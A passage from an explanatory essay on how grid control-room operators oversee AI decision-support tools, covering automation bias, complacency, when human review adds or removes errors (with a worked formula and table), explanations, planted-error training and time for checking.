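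In the experiment with 56 students, all three aids improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control. But students who used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. The students had no prior experience with the simulation. A veteran operator starts with far more skill but could lose some of it over years of relying on a tool.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, found that complacency, or poor monitoring of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The WECC operators of 2011, who were handling alarms and phone calls, would have had little attention left to check an AI tool.

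Decision support can also improve situational awareness. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that detects faults and recommends procedures in a simulated chemical plant. Results from 47 participants indicated that the system reduced perceived workload and increased situational awareness. A tool that directs operators to the right readings may leave them more time to understand what they see.

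### When advice improves decisions

Abbas and colleagues also describe a nuclear power plant experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. A grid control room could gain as much from a tool that finds the right emergency procedure, provided the procedure exists and the tool has correct data.

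Advice can be worth having even if people sometimes follow its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%.

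These figures compare people with and without the tool. They do not show whether a person using the tool does better than the tool alone, which a company needs to know if it relies on human review to catch the tool's errors.

### When human review makes the result worse

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a tool is right 95% of the time, and that hurried operators correct half of its errors but wrongly override 5% of its good advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and the operators correct 25 of them. They also override 47.5 of the 950 good ones, on average. That leaves 72.5 wrong decisions, an error rate of 7.25%, compared with 5% if they had always followed the tool.

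In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that operators correct, and w the share of good advice that they wrongly override, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of errors only if

c / w > (1 − e) / e

If a tool is right 95% of the time, operators would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a good one. If it is right 99% of the time, they would have to be 99 times as likely.

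| Tool is right | Errors corrected | Good advice overridden | Error rate without review | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 7.25% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5.75% |
| 95% | 50% | 2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 80% | 2% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 50% | 5% | 30% | 18.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |

With this tool, reducing wrong overrides from 5% to 2% of good recommendations helps more than raising the share of bad recommendations that operators correct from 50% to 80%. Good recommendations are so common that even a small rate of wrong overrides adds up.

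The last two rows show what could happen in a cascade, when the tool is less reliable. Human review then helps even if operators catch only a fifth of the tool's errors. A company that dropped review because it added errors on ordinary days could therefore lose that protection in an emergency.

Operators can also review selectively. Suppose the tool attaches a warning to 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If operators review only those 100, with the same skill as before, they correct 20 errors and wrongly override three good recommendations. The final error rate drops to 3.3%. This result depends on how well the warnings identify errors, because nobody reviews the ten wrong recommendations that lack one.

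The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. Rejecting a good redispatch plan on a quiet morning may only cost money, while carrying out a bad one could overload a line. In the original example, review is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That will often be true of preventive work, but it is less clear during a cascade, when rejecting a correct recommendation to shed load could black out a city.

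### Explanations and displays

Explanations could help operators judge advice, but they take time to read. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research in several fields, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that detailed explanations can overwhelm users and reinforce automation bias. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust, since their participant objected to the quality of the recommendations.

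A useful explanation would give the operator specifics to check, such as the line at risk, the contingency that would overload it, and the meter readings that support or contradict the model. An explanation that only repeats the model's reasoning would look just as convincing if the model wrongly treated an out-of-service line as in service.

Showing operators the evidence before the advice is more promising. GridOptions first shows the congestion expected if they do nothing, then lets them compare several remedies. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue that showing operators evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The idea is plausible, but the TenneT study did not test it with bad options. All the options could also rely on the same faulty model.

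A stricter version would ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the tool's. The X-ray study used this order, and wrong feedback still reduced accuracy. Recording a judgement first also takes time. An operator planning for tomorrow can easily compare four options, but one trying to save the Ramon transformer in 2011 would have had only about a minute and a half.

### Training with planted errors

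Simulator training can let operators experience a tool's failures safely, but it has to include the kinds they need to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants on a process-control simulation. Some experienced the diagnostic aid missing faults during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses were better at noticing later faults that the aid did not report, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

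A grid company that trains operators only on missed alarms may therefore leave them unprepared for a harmful redispatch plan. The simulator should also present plausible but wrong recommendations, such as a plan that relieves a line by overloading a neighbour's transformer or relies on generators that a remedial action scheme would trip.

The wider evidence on training is mixed. The review of complacency and bias concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulation experiment in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Training may reduce errors without eliminating them.

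Planting errors in training could also make operators too suspicious. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a record of reliable work. A few planted errors may therefore be enough to change behaviour, but too many could lead operators to override good advice. Trainers should measure both missed errors and wrong overrides, because the worked example shows that a small rise in wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

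A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Check the box!* describes flight simulations in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. A reliability coordinator who sees only the tool's recommendation and the first operator's approval may repeat the mistake. A second reviewer would be more useful with a separate source of data.

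### Practice without the tool and time to check

Operators could maintain their skills by regularly practicing without the tool, using only conventional contingency analysis and written procedures in some simulator sessions or quiet shifts. The students' difficulty in returning to manual control supports this approach, although the experiment did not test how much practice would prevent that difficulty. Companies could find out by timing operators in the simulator when the tool fails without warning.

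It is not clear that reserving time for checking would help operators catch wrong recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, possibly because the effect depends on the task.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, offers some support. One automated aid carried out its plan unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. People who used it spent more time checking the diagnosis than those who had to carry out the actions themselves, and they coped better when the automation later failed completely. But the two groups worked under different time pressure and improved with practice, so the veto period may not have caused the difference.

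A grid company could require operators to spend a minimum time checking recommendations for outage plans and day-ahead switching, where a ten-minute delay does little harm. During a cascade, the same requirement could delay an action until it no longer works. Operators would have to do most of the checking in advance, by testing a load-shedding instruction in the simulator and agreeing on the readings that should trigger it. They would then need to confirm only those readings before acting.
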